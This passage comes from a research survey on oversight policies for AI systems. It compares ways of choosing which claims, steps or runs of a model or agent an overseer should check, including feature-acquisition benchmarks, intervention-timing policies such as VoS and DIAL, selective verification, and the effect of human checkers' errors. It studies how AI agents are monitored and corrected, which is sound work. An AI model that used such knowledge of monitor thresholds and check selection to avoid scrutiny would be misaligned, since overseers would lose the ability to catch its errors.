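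A claim about the grade of steel is a *context claim*. In a written argument, a context claim identifies which case of a proof, which definition or which contract clause applies. An overseer who checks it learns which part of the argument to read, but not whether that part is sound.

Many context claims also give information about the answer, because a model often assumes one case, as in "this is a footbridge, so the lower load applies". If that claim is false, the calculation that follows uses the wrong load. Checking the claim is therefore useful on its own, and a greedy rule can detect that value. The steel example is harder for a greedy rule because the model covered both cases.

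In *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition*, Li and Oliva (2024) call a feature that plays this role a "guiding" feature. A policy has to start with this feature to benefit from it, even though the feature may reveal nothing about the answer on its own.

Schütz and colleagues built an artificial dataset, CUBE-NM, to test whether policies can do this. Each case belongs to one of eight classes and one of *n* contexts, and has one context feature and *n* blocks of ten other features. In each case, only three of the block features carry information about the class, all in the block that matches the context. The other block features have the neutral value 0.5, with random noise in some versions. The context feature is statistically independent of the class, so its information gain is zero and a greedy policy does not favor starting with it.

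For the version without noise, they prove that a greedy policy needs an average of

13(2*n* + 1)/16

features to identify the class with certainty, if all features cost the same. With two or more contexts, the best policy needs 3.25, one for the context and 2.25 for the class.

| Contexts | Greedy, average | Best policy, average | Greedy, worst case | Best policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
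| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.06 | 3.25 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 | 15 | 4 |

In one sentence, Schütz and colleagues swap the two averages for three contexts, but their formula and proof give 5.6875 for the greedy policy.

The greedy policy is slow because a value of 0.5 may come from either a block that does not matter or the right block at a position that is neutral for this class. So the policy tries the same position in one block after another. With three contexts, it needs 2.6 features on average just to learn the right block's value at the first position.

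### How the methods compare in AFABench

CUBE-NM shows what planning can achieve when the data require it. Schütz and colleagues also wanted to know whether planning is worth the extra computation on ordinary data, so they tested the following methods on nine real datasets and four artificial ones, using the datasets' own values in place of a person's checks.

| Kind of method | Names | How it chooses |
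|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | PT-S, CAE-S | Uses the same features for every case |
| Greedy | EDDI, GDFS, DIME | Estimates which feature gives the most information about the answer |
| Reinforcement learning | JAFA, OL, ODIN | Learns by trial and error which sequences pay off |
| Planning without reinforcement learning | AACO | Searches for a good set of features, then acquires one of them |

AACO finds past cases that resemble the current one on the features it already has. It uses them to estimate the expected loss for many possible sets of further features, and adds a penalty for acquiring each set. It picks the set with the lowest total, acquires only the one feature that would lower the loss most, and repeats the search. It stops when the best set is empty. Because it scores whole sets, it can detect features that are useful only together. But it does not account for the possibility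 that a later choice could depend on an earlier result.

The real datasets included medical records, bank marketing data, particle physics measurements and images. In the main comparison, every method on a given dataset used the same predictor, which Schütz and colleagues had trained on cases with randomly hidden features. Some methods normally train their own predictor, and one of them might otherwise have scored well because it predicted better rather than because it chose features better.

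When there was a penalty for each feature acquired, the greedy methods were often among the best. Planning had a clear advantage on CUBE-NM, on images of clothing (FashionMNIST) and on data from a clinical trial (ACTG175), and AACO did well on all three. The reinforcement-learning methods generally did worse than AACO, although JAFA matched it at predicting deaths in intensive care. Many of them also gave very different results from run to run. The set-up may partly explain this, because they all got the same amount of training and mostly kept the settings from their original papers.

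Planning helped less under a fixed budget. Schütz and colleagues suggest this is because a planning policy can no longer give extra budget to the cases that need it, and because greedy methods catch up once the budget is large. A fixed list was among the best methods for diabetes, bank marketing and intensive care, so in some settings a fixed checklist may work as well for an overseer as an adaptive policy.

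Schütz and colleagues also looked at which features the methods chose on CUBE-NM with five contexts. Only OL regularly acquired the context feature, though not always first, and it had the best results at small budgets. JAFA never acquired the context. AACO beat the greedy methods without using it, and can never choose it first, because the context alone does not lower the expected loss. GDFS, a greedy method, sometimes acquired the context, which they attribute to randomness in training. A policy designed to plan may therefore fail to plan, and good results do not prove that it has found the best sequence.

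Another artificial dataset tested whether the methods respond to feature costs. It contained low-cost features and copies that carried the same kind of information at twice the cost. Of the four methods whose choices Schütz and colleagues examined, only OL consistently avoided the higher-cost copies at every budget. AACO sometimes chose them, because it considers cost when it picks a set of features but not when it picks one feature from the set. An overseer who chose checks this way might spend an hour on one when a half-hour check would have told her as much.

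### A second comparison

Aronsson and Chehreghani, who both worked on AFABench, later reached a different ranking of the planning methods. Their paper, *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026), introduced a method called NM-PPG. Its training data contain every feature of every case, so the result of any choice is already known. During training, NM-PPG replaces each all-or-nothing choice with a weighted mixture of choices. This makes it possible to calculate how a small change in an early choice would affect the final loss, and to adjust the policy accordingly.

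They compared it with seven other methods on eight real datasets and four artificial ones, all four of which required planning. The scores below are areas under the curve of predictive performance against cost, so higher is better. GSMRL is a reinforcement-learning method by Li and Oliva that also uses a model of how the features depend on one another.

| Method | Artificial data, price | Real data, price | Artificial data, fixed budget | Real data, fixed budget |
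|---|---|---|---|---|
| NM-PPG (planning) | 0.894 | 0.705 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| GSMRL (planning) | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.664 | 0.674 |
| AACO (planning) | 0.657 | 0.628 | 0.443 | 0.629 |
| GDFS (greedy) | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.480 | 0.686 |

AACO had the lowest overall score of all eight methods here, whereas it had been one of the strongest in AFABench. GSMRL, a reinforcement learning method that AFABench had not included, did well. Aronsson and Chehreghani also used different versions of CUBE-NM, with noise and unequal costs. The ranking of planning methods depends on such details, but both comparisons found that greedy choice was competitive on many real datasets. On real data, NM-PPG's lead over GDFS was 0.023 with a price and only 0.003 under a fixed budget.

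The results on individual medical datasets make the case for planning look even weaker. On breast-cancer data, NM-PPG always measured the activity of the same gene first and used the result to choose the next measurement. It was right about 68% of the time, compared with 57% for GDFS at similar cost. But across all costs, another greedy method, DIME, did nearly as well as NM-PPG, scoring 0.693 to its 0.701. On diabetes data, NM-PPG started with the patient's age and selected a costly blood test only for some patients, while GDFS usually selected the test right away. GDFS scored slightly higher, 0.557 to 0.545, even though NM-PPG's sequence looks more sensible.

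Aronsson and Chehreghani expect greedy choice to be close to optimal when the combined benefit of features is roughly the sum of their separate benefits, when the best next choice depends little on later observations, or when all features are about equally hard to obtain. They expect planning to matter when features are informative only together, when one feature shows which others are relevant, or when an easily obtained feature can show that a harder one is unnecessary. An overseer could look for the same signs in an argument. Planning probably helps little with a derivation that has forty similar steps in a row, but it may help a lot with a proof that has six cases.

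The form of the budget also affects the scores. Averaged over the artificial and real datasets, every method scored higher with a price than under a fixed budget. Part of the reason is that a policy that respects a fixed budget is also allowed when there is only a price, so the best policy with a price does at least as well at the same average cost. On one version of CUBE-NM, NM-PPG was right 94.5% of the time at an average cost of 4.61. Under fixed budgets of 4 and 5, it was right 75.9% and 86.5% of the time, and it needed a budget of 7 to reach 94.9%. Comparing a planning method that has a price with a greedy method that has a fixed budget would therefore exaggerate the benefit of planning.

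### Working backwards from the last check

*BRiG-AFA* (Feng, Li and Li, 2026) learns good sequences of checks backwards from the last one, whereas reinforcement learning has to discover them by trying them. It first trains a network to predict the loss after acquiring one more feature. It then trains a second network, for when two features are left to acquire, to predict the loss from acquiring a given feature now and using the first network to choose the last one. A third network builds on the second, and so on up to the full budget. In use, the policy picks the feature with the lowest predicted final loss, using the network that matches the number of features left to acquire.

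Feng and colleagues also ran a greedy version that used the first network at every step. Both versions had the same predictor and the same information, so the differences between them come from planning. They were tested on another artificial dataset named CUBE-NM, smaller than the one in AFABench, with twelve yes-or-no features. One feature is a noisy guide to which of two groups of three features matters. When the policy could acquire two features, planning raised accuracy from 64.11% to 68.95%, a gain of 4.84 percentage points with a standard error of 2.17. With three, the gain was 4.39 points with a standard error of 1.10, and it appeared in all five runs. With eight, the gain shrank to 0.75 points, since the policy could acquire most of the twelve features anyway.

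On FashionMNIST, limited to 20 pixels, planning beat the greedy version by 10.20 points with four pixels. But the greedy version was a weak baseline. Averaged over five budgets, its accuracy was 52.57%, compared with 52.40% for pixels in random order and 56.07% for planning. A stronger greedy method might have closed much of the gap.

On particle physics data, planning did 0.78 and 0.98 points worse than greedy choice with two and four features, respectively, and 0.93 points better with both eight and sixteen. Feng and colleagues think errors can build up because each network learns from the previous network's predictions. They acknowledge that they did not compare their method with other recent ones, that every feature had the same cost, and that the policy could not stop early. The three datasets, one of them artificial, are too few to support general claims.

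### The records that a planning policy needs

All of these methods learn from cases in which every feature is known. An overseer would therefore need past answers in which someone had checked every claim. Real records will usually have gaps, because earlier overseers checked the claims that looked doubtful and skipped the rest.

Gaps in the records can make a policy look better or worse than it is. Suppose a new policy wants to check step 12, but the records contain no result for that step. An evaluator can block the request and let the policy choose something else. Von Kleist and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations did this without correcting for the bias it causes. They derive corrections, which are simplest when the decision to check a claim depended only on information that is always recorded. If earlier overseers followed a hunch they never wrote down, the corrections need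 further assumptions about why results are missing.

Written arguments also lack a fixed list of things to check. The benchmarks use the same features for every case, and concept models use the same concepts, so a policy can learn, for example, that a patient's age is worth asking about first. But step 12 of one derivation doesn't correspond to step 12 of another, so a policy for written arguments has to learn from properties that steps share, such as the kind of claim a step makes or the model's confidence in it.

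## Do learned policies beat simple rules?

An overseer can apply a simple rule like "check the most uncertain claim first" to a new kind of task straight away. A learned policy first needs records of past cases, and collecting them may take more work than the policy saves. How well the policy chooses claims to check depends largely on what those records measure.

### Four ways to learn a policy

| Way of learning | What the policy learns | Data it needs |
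|---|---|---|
| Tuning a few weights | How to balance uncertainty, influence and cost | Some cases with known claims and answers |
| Imitating an oracle greedy policy | Which check the oracle would pick next | Many cases in which every claim and the answer are known |
| Reinforcement learning | Which sequences of checks pay off | The same, plus a large number of trial runs |
| Predicting the measured effect | How much a correction at a given point improves the result | Pairs of runs from the same point, one with the correction and one without |

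CooP only requires tuning the weights it gives to uncertainty and influence. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning to Receive Help* by trying 16 combinations, which took up to 45 minutes. Tuning so few weights takes little data, but it can only rebalance scores that someone has already designed.

An oracle greedy policy supplies much richer examples, because it picks the most helpful next check for every training case. But a policy that imitates it learns only how often each check is best, and not how much the check helps. Suppose that in 60% of similar cases the oracle picks claim F, which raises the chance of a right answer by 0.01. In the other 40% it picks claim G, which raises it by 0.5. Neither check helps in the cases where the oracle picks the other. The imitator will pick F, although checking G raises the chance of a right answer by 0.2 on average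 and checking F raises it by only 0.006.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by learning from the final reward, but its results so far have been poor. It did no better than a random order on chest X-rays, and it generally did worse than AACO in AFABench.

A policy that predicts the measured effect comes closest to the value of information, because it predicts the improvement directly. Measuring the effect takes one more run of *f* for a concept model. For a language model that works through a task in steps, someone has to return it to an earlier step, make the correction and rerun the task from there.

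### A concept model trained with its own policy

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues combined imitation with training on the final answer. Their model, IntCEM, short for "intervention-aware concept embedding model", describes each concept with two lists of numbers. One list, *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup>, describes the image on the assumption that concept *i* is present, and the other, *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−</sup>, on the assumption that it is absent. The last stage receives a mixture of the two,

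*p<sub>i</sub>* *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> + (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−</sup>,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is again the probability of the concept. A correction sets *p<sub>i</sub>* to 1 or 0.

Each training step simulates a series of checks, with the dataset's labels in place of an overseer:

1. The training program corrects each group of concepts with probability 0.25.
2. It draws a number of further checks, *T*, between one and a limit that rises from two to six during training.
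3. The policy sees the current mixtures and which concepts have been corrected, and picks the next one. The program corrects it, and the policy picks again until it has made *T* choices.
4. The program adjusts the model and the policy together to reduce a combined loss.

The loss has three parts. One penalizes wrong concept predictions, and another penalizes the policy for picking a different concept from the oracle. The third penalizes wrong answers. If ℓ<sub>0</sub> is the loss on the answer before the policy's checks and ℓ<sub>*T*</sub> the loss after them, it equals

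(ℓ<sub>0</sub> + γ<sup>*T*</sup> ℓ<sub>*T*</sub>) / (1 + γ<sup>*T*</sup>).

With γ set to 1.1, a wrong answer after six checks counts about 1.8 times as much as one before any checks. The policy learns from this third part as well as by imitation, because the program can calculate how a small change in the policy's choices would affect the final answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested IntCEM on birds, celebrity faces and sums of handwritten digits. Its learned policy did as well as CooP or better, and they describe it as up to about twice as fast. On birds, the learned policy took 2.9 milliseconds to choose a concept, compared with 4.8 for CooP, but "most uncertain first" also took 2.9. On faces, the learned policy was no faster than CooP.

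The policy's speed at choosing checks hardly matters to an overseer, whose own checks take far longer. Training IntCEM also took about 60% longer per pass through the bird images than training the same kind of model without a policy, and it needed more passes. At the average times reported, the policy would have to choose about four million checks before the time it saved made up for the extra training time.

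### How much of the gain comes from choosing

Unlike earlier models, IntCEM has a policy for choosing checks and is trained to use corrections. The training with corrections seems to matter more than the policy. After many corrections on birds and faces, IntCEM with concepts corrected in random order was more accurate than an ordinary concept embedding model with concepts chosen by the oracle. Random order cannot be better than the oracle's, so the difference must come from the model.

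Measuring the benefit of choosing requires keeping the model fixed and changing only the policy. On the same trained IntCEM, the learned policy's advantage over CooP ranged from none to modest. The learned policy also beat one trained to imitate the oracle after IntCEM's training had finished. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that learning the policy jointly with the model is better than learning it afterwards, but the two policies were trained very differently. The later policy learned from 5,000 examples of the oracle's choices. The joint policy saw roughly a million on the bird task, judging by the number of images and passes, and also learned from the final answers.

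The policy also helped during training. A version of IntCEM that had no learned policy and was trained on randomly chosen corrections did clearly worse when tested, so training on well-chosen corrections apparently makes a model better at using corrections in general. An overseer might therefore benefit from a learned policy even if she never uses it to choose which claims to verify.

The training brought no improvement when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied it to ordinary concept bottleneck models that pass on probabilities. IntCEM's lists of numbers can carry information about the image beyond the concept they describe, and a correction lets the last stage use more of it. This helps accuracy but makes it less clear what a correction means. The bird results also depend on the species-wide labels discussed earlier, which make corrections look more useful than a person's corrections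 would be.

### Predicting failure and predicting benefit

The other recent experiments use *agents*, language models that carry out a task by issuing commands and reading the results. A common way to oversee an agent is to estimate the chance that it will fail and intervene when that chance passes a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that this answers the wrong question. If *h* is everything the agent has done so far, the benefit of intervening is

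τ(*h*) = Q<sub>intervene</sub>(*h*) − Q<sub>continue</sub>(*h*),

where each Q is the expected payoff of that option after costs. A failure score describes only the second term. Two runs can both have an 82% chance of failing, but a stronger model might be able to rescue one of them while the other is already beyond help.

They tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. They returned each agent to a chosen step and tried three options from there: continue, hand the task to an expert program, or quit. They trained several policies with the same 26 features, kind of predictor and way of setting thresholds, changing only what the policy learned to predict. They measured *regret*, the average gap between the payoff of the chosen option and that of the best one. Policies that predicted failure had a regret of 0.513. Those that predicted the payoff of a handoff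 had 0.094, and those that predicted the payoffs of both handing off and continuing had 0.069.

Recalibrating the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged, because the runs kept the same ranking. Among runs with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was the best option in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of run were mixed across the whole range.

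The expert program made these handoffs unusually effective, so Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tested handoffs to a real language model, GPT-5.4, on 300 new tasks. The policy trained on the effects of intervening handed over 35% of the tasks and 45% succeeded, while the failure threshold handed over 48% and 37% succeeded. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks because the intervention, in which the same model rechecked its own answer, seldom helped.

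Extra computation can even help less when a model is more uncertain. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, studied when an agent should use extra computation to try out several actions before committing to one. On a fact-checking task, the benefit tended to be smaller when one model was more uncertain about its next words (rank correlation −0.156), but larger when another model was more uncertain (+0.428). They suggest that an agent may be uncertain because it has several workable options, which are worth comparing, or because it lacks information, in which case comparing options achieves little.

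An experiment with a question-answering task supports only half of this explanation. Giving the agent the relevant evidence in advance raised the correlation from −0.041 to +0.311, as expected. Restricting the evidence also raised the correlation, to +0.119, although the explanation implies it should have fallen.

Their policy, DIAL, learns the direction separately for each task and model. At every training step, it flips a coin to decide whether to compare the agent's usual action with the one that extra computation recommends. If so, it tries both and records which leads to the better result. It then fits a logistic regression to a few features, such as the step number, the uncertainty and the number of available actions. DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model, compared with six rules that either assume a fixed direction or use a fixed amount of computation.

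Most of that advantage seems to come from learning the direction. Reversing DIAL's weights lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 points on the three tasks with the strongest signals. Replacing the logistic regression with a neural network changed the result by less than a point on the one task where this was tried.

### Correcting an agent at every step

DIAL decides about one step at a time, but an overseer with a single correction to make needs to know which step of a run would benefit most. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this directly. They took 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three benchmarks. AppWorld asks for code that operates simulated apps, ALFWorld is the household simulation, and WebShop is a simulated online store. They returned each run to every step but the last, made a correction there and let the agent finish.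 They repeated this with four correction mechanisms:

- *Reflection* has the agent compare its progress with its goal.
- *Critic feedback* has a critic check the work so far and suggest a better next action.
- *Stronger-model assistance* has another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write the next action.
- *Memory-based guidance* has an advisor diagnose the problem with the help of notes on the agent's past failures.

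Models made all the corrections, and no people took part. For each correction, the researchers recorded the change in the final score,

Δ<sub>*m*</sub>(τ, *t*) = S(τ<sup>*m*,*t*</sup>) − S(τ),

where S(τ) is the score of the original run and S(τ<sup>*m*,*t*</sup>) is the score after a correction by mechanism *m* at step *t*. The resulting *stepwise outcome table* holds about 82,000 of these continuations, or roughly eleven steps per run for each mechanism.

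A successful run already has the full score, so a correction cannot raise it. On AppWorld, a correction at a random step lowered the average score of successful runs under every mechanism. The worst mechanism turned about 14% of Gemma's successes into failures, and 32% of Qwen's.

They then compared the outcomes with 14 uncertainty signals calculated from the probabilities that the agent's model gave to words. On AppWorld, a classifier that used all the signals was moderately good at detecting failure. It ranked a failed run above a successful one up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the signals that were best at detecting failed runs were not the best at finding the steps where a correction helped. The correlation between the signals' rankings on these two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

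The most useful signal for finding the right step was the model's own probability that the step was correct, but even this was a poor guide. Within a failed run, its median rank correlation with the benefit of memory-based guidance was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For every signal, the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs. The model's probability was also among the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma, and for Qwen it pointed slightly the wrong way.

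The best step at which to intervene also depends on the type of correction. Two correction mechanisms could often rescue the same runs, but their rankings of where to intervene within a run were barely correlated (0.02 to 0.19). An overseer who plans to point out a missed requirement may therefore need to look at a different step from one who plans to write the next command herself.

### A policy trained on the measured effects

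Li, Duan and colleagues used the table to train a policy called VoS ("value of steering"), which predicts the effect of memory-based guidance at each step from all 14 signals and the step number. *Offline*, it processes a finished run without access to the score and returns to the step with the highest predicted benefit. *Online*, it monitors a run in progress and intervenes as soon as the predicted benefit passes a threshold.

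The threshold limits the harm to successful runs. It is based on the highest benefit the policy predicted at any step of each successful run in the training data. With 100 such runs and a harm budget of 10%, only ten of them would receive a correction. The budget is whichever value between 5% and 30% gives the best score on the training runs. When the researchers raised it to 100%, the gain shrank in nine of the twelve settings.

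VoS improved on uncorrected runs in all 12 settings (three benchmarks, two agents, offline and online), by 7.8 points on average. Almost half of the total gain comes from Qwen on ALFWorld, where VoS added 25.9 points offline and 18.6 online. The average gain over the other ten settings is 4.9 points.

The study also compared VoS with five earlier methods. Three apply a threshold to a single signal. The other two are learned policies: DIAL, and a classifier by Barbi, Yoran and Geva that predicts whether a run will succeed. VoS beat the strongest of the five in 11 of the 12 settings, and its average lead was 2.9 points. The table shows the online results as percentages.

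| Benchmark and agent | No correction | Best threshold rule | Best of all five rivals | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

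In five of these six settings, the strongest rival was itself a learned policy. Online, VoS beat the best threshold rule by an average of 2.7 points, but the best rival overall by only 1.2. It led by more offline, where it can compare every step before choosing one.

Li, Duan and colleagues tested how much the training target mattered by changing only what the policy learned to predict, keeping the signals and the correction the same. The test used Gemma on AppWorld, where uncorrected runs score 69.0.

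| What the policy learned to predict | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run fails | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Whether a correction helps, yes or no | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| How well the agent does from here without a correction | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| Whether the step is correct, as judged afterwards | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| The measured effect of a correction | 73.4 | 73.6 |

Offline, a policy that predicted failure gained almost nothing. A policy that used labels for correct and incorrect steps gained more, but it targeted the wrong part of the run. In runs that a correction could rescue, the first error usually came in the last third, while corrections helped most in the middle. Corrections also helped less at steps judged incorrect than at steps judged correct. Targeting mistaken steps instead of correctable ones reduced the gain by about two points. Online, choosing steps by the measured effect of correcting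 them led by only 1.0 to 1.5 points, which is within the variation between random splits of the data.

VoS did not learn to choose well among the four mechanisms. With Gemma, a version that could pick any of them at every step did slightly worse than memory-based guidance alone in five of the six settings and slightly better in the other. Corrections after the first also added little. For every method that helped on AppWorld with Gemma, one correction achieved at least 70% of the best gain from up to five.

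### Deciding when to call a verifier

A policy can also choose which answers to verify. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, attempt mathematics problems and then decided whether to have the same model verify its answer. For each verification, the model had to carry out at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, and repair the answer if one failed. They trained the policy on 2,000 problems for which they knew whether verifying had turned a wrong answer into a right one. These are the results on 500 test problems from the MATH benchmark:

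| Policy | Answers verified | Accuracy | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never verify | 0% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Always verify | 100% | 75.5% | 2.2% |
| Rule based on estimated difficulty | 91.4% | 74.9% | 2.2% |
| Learned, from a few simple features | 45.0% | 75.9% | 1.0% |
| Learned, by a language model that reads the attempt | 48.2% | 76.3% | 1.0% |
| Never verify, but allow a longer first attempt | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |

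The learned policies did less harm than verifying everything and used about half as many verifications. Their lead in accuracy was small, and for the best policy it was not statistically significant. The policy mostly learned to detect attempts that had been cut off at the length limit. Only 12% of those attempts were right, compared with 98% of the attempts that finished.

A much simpler rule would therefore do nearly as well. The accuracies that Dip and colleagues report for finished and unfinished attempts imply that verifying only the unfinished attempts would score 75.7%. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems that the policy had not trained on, the same rule would match the learned policy's 94.5%. Doubling the length limit for the first attempt removed most of the problem and gave about the same accuracy on both sets, with 28% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes)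 on MATH.

Policies can also allocate verifier calls within a solution. In Qu (2026), *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, a language model with one billion parameters proposes several possible next steps at each point of a solution. A filter removes steps that break explicit rules, such as by using an undefined symbol. A learned score ranks the rest, and a process reward model checks only the top few. This method solved 55.2% of problems with an average of 44.8 calls to the process reward model. Beam search, which always keeps the four best partial solutions, solved 51.8% with 64 calls. The method therefore used 30% fewer calls, although the abstract gives the reduction as 44%.

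It is unclear how much of this comes from learning. The filter alone raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.6%, and ranking steps by their estimated distance from the goal raised it to 51.8%. Accuracy then rose to 55.2% with two changes made together, a score trained on the verifier's past decisions and a variable number of checks. Qu argues that closely matched candidates need more checking, but the formula for the number of checks, as printed, assigns more when the scores are far apart.

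The goal also differs from an overseer's. The learned score ranks steps higher when the verifier will probably accept them, because the system needs a good step to continue from. An engineer checking a finished calculation would want to start with the steps most likely to fail.

### Four tests for a learned policy

A learned policy should beat a strong simple rule that uses the same model and the same information. The gain should be large enough to justify collecting the training data, and the policy should still work on new tasks.

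The comparisons of training targets are the cleanest, because they kept the predictor and everything else the same. The main comparison between VoS and its rivals is less clean. One rival steps in when the agent's confidence in its own step is low. Offline on AppWorld with Gemma, it scored 68.1 with reflection as its correction and 72.2 with memory-based guidance. VoS scored 73.4, so most of the original gap in that setting came from the correction, not the choice of step. VoS still led in 11 of 12 settings when every method used the same guidance. But the two learned rivals used only the step number and one kind of uncertainty, while VoS used 14 signals, which probably explains part of its lead over them.

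Thresholds on uncertainty are often weaker than rules that ignore uncertainty. On ALFWorld with Qwen, a rule that corrects every run once, at a step chosen from the training data, scored 69.0. Offline, the best of the five rivals scored 64.9 and VoS scored 78.4. The same rule lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points on AppWorld, so its success depends heavily on the task. In a second experiment by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, handing over at every point tested gave a regret of 0.263, slightly better than the failure threshold's 0.286, but the learned policy's regret was 0.088.

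Using no extra computation can work better than a learned policy. On Plancraft, a benchmark of crafting tasks, DIAL beat all six of its rivals with one model and succeeded 23.3% of the time, but the agent succeeded 29.8% of the time without any extra computation. Li, Huang and colleagues left out policies trained by reinforcement learning, so their results don't show which way of learning is best.

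Another strong rule is to re-run the agent from an earlier step without advice, which can change the result on its own. When Li, Duan and colleagues subtracted the effect of re-running from the same step, the offline gain on ALFWorld with Qwen fell from 25.9 to 17.3 points. VoS remained the best policy in 10 of 12 settings.

VoS uses only one of the four mechanisms, so its training needs roughly a quarter of the 82,000 continuations. That is practical when a model makes the corrections and software scores the results. If a person spent five minutes on each of 20,000 corrections, the work would take nearly 1,700 hours. Smaller samples may be enough, since Zhang, Wan and colleagues kept 92% of their gain with a quarter of the trial handoffs. But even a smaller sample requires an environment that can return exactly to an earlier state, which is possible for a simulated shop but not for an agent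 that has already sent real emails.

*New tasks.* The policies generally work on new examples of the tasks they trained on, but there is little evidence that they work on new kinds of task. The selective verification policy carried over from MATH to GSM8K without retraining, but it had learned to spot unfinished attempts, which are easy to recognize on any task. Verification itself stopped being useful on questions about everyday knowledge, where verifying every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. DIAL needs new training for each combination of task and model because its signals can reverse direction, and VoS needs new outcomes for each benchmark, agent and mechanism.

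An engineer with one unfamiliar calculation to check has no such data, and these experiments give her no reason to prefer a policy trained on something else. She would do better to start with a simple rule that accounts for how each step affects the answer. But a company that runs the same agent on similar tasks thousands of times a day can measure which corrections help and train a policy on the results.

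## When the checker is a person

In most experiments on concept models, the result of each check came from dataset labels, so it was right by definition. A person can misread a correct step and reject it, or miss the error in a wrong one. Such mistakes make a check less valuable and can change which claim an overseer should check first.

### What mistakes do to the value of a check

Suppose the engineer from the worked example passes 30% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones. Claim A, about the load formula, still has a probability of 0.9, so she passes it with probability

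0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885.

If the overseer passes A, it is true with probability 0.855 / 0.885 = 0.966. The whole answer is then right with probability 0.966 × 0.975 = 0.942, and accepting it is worth 0.71. If she rejects A, there is a 39% chance that A is true, but the answer is too doubtful to accept. Her expected value with the check is 0.885 × 0.71 = 0.628, which is 0.24 more than accepting without a check, compared with a gain of 0.40 from a perfect check.

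Most of the loss comes from the false claims she passes. In 3% of cases she misses a false formula and loses 4, which is an average loss of 0.12 across all cases. In 4.5% of cases she rejects a true one and gives up an answer worth 0.875, which is an average loss of 0.04.

If she passes a share β of false claims and rejects a share α of true ones, the check on A is worth

0.4(1 − β) − 0.7875α,

or zero if this is negative. A negative result means that her rejections are so unreliable that she should ignore them. Good's theorem, which says that free information never hurts on average, therefore still holds, but only if she knows how often she is wrong. If she passes 30% of false claims, rejects 40% of true ones and treats every rejection as final, she ends up 0.035 worse off than if she had not checked at all.

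| The engineer's mistakes | Value of checking A | Value of checking C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.0875 |
| Passes 30% of false claims, rejects 5% of true ones | 0.24 | 0.0375 |
| Passes 70% of false claims, rejects 10% of true ones | 0.04 | 0 |

A ranks above C in every row, so she should still check A if she is equally bad at checking both. But she may be worse at checking A, because judging whether a load formula suits this kind of bridge takes experience, while checking C may only mean comparing a number with a steel certificate. If she makes the mistakes in the last row on A and none on C, she should check C.

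The effort a check takes can change which claim should be checked first, even when the checker's mistakes alone would not. Suppose A takes her 20 minutes, C takes one, and each minute subtracts 0.01 from the value of the check. If her checks are perfect, A is still the better choice, with a net value of 0.20 against 0.0775 for C. If she passes 30% of false formulas and rejects 5% of true ones, but makes no mistakes on C, the net value of checking A falls to 0.04 and C comes first.

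Mistakes can also make it worthwhile to check the same claim twice. Suppose the engineer has passed A, and a colleague who makes mistakes at the same 30% and 5% rates has time for one check. Checking A again is worth 0.053, while checking C is worth only 0.016. The policies in the earlier sections never recheck a claim, so they could not choose A here. These figures assume that the two engineers make mistakes independently. If the formula would mislead both in the same way, the second check adds nothing.

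### How people correct a concept model

Few studies have measured how well people correct a model's intermediate claims. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people recruited online. Each participant sorted ten items into two classes. The model had classified eight of the ten correctly, but participants did not know this and never learned whether their own answers were right. To encourage effort, the experiments offered a bonus to the most accurate participants.

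Bogani and colleagues assigned each person at random to one of four conditions:

- no support from the model;
- the model's predicted answer only;
- the predicted answer and six concepts, each shown as detected or not detected;
- the same display, with the option to change any concept and see the new prediction.

The first study had 363 participants, who judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts included time pressure, a request for a reply and a warning about a problem. The second had 342 participants, who told two species of sparrow apart using visible features such as a striped chest or a white throat. These are the percentages of items that people classified correctly:

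| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted answer | 81 | 79 |
| Predicted answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Predicted answer and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |

On the email task, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. But seeing the concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the predicted answer.

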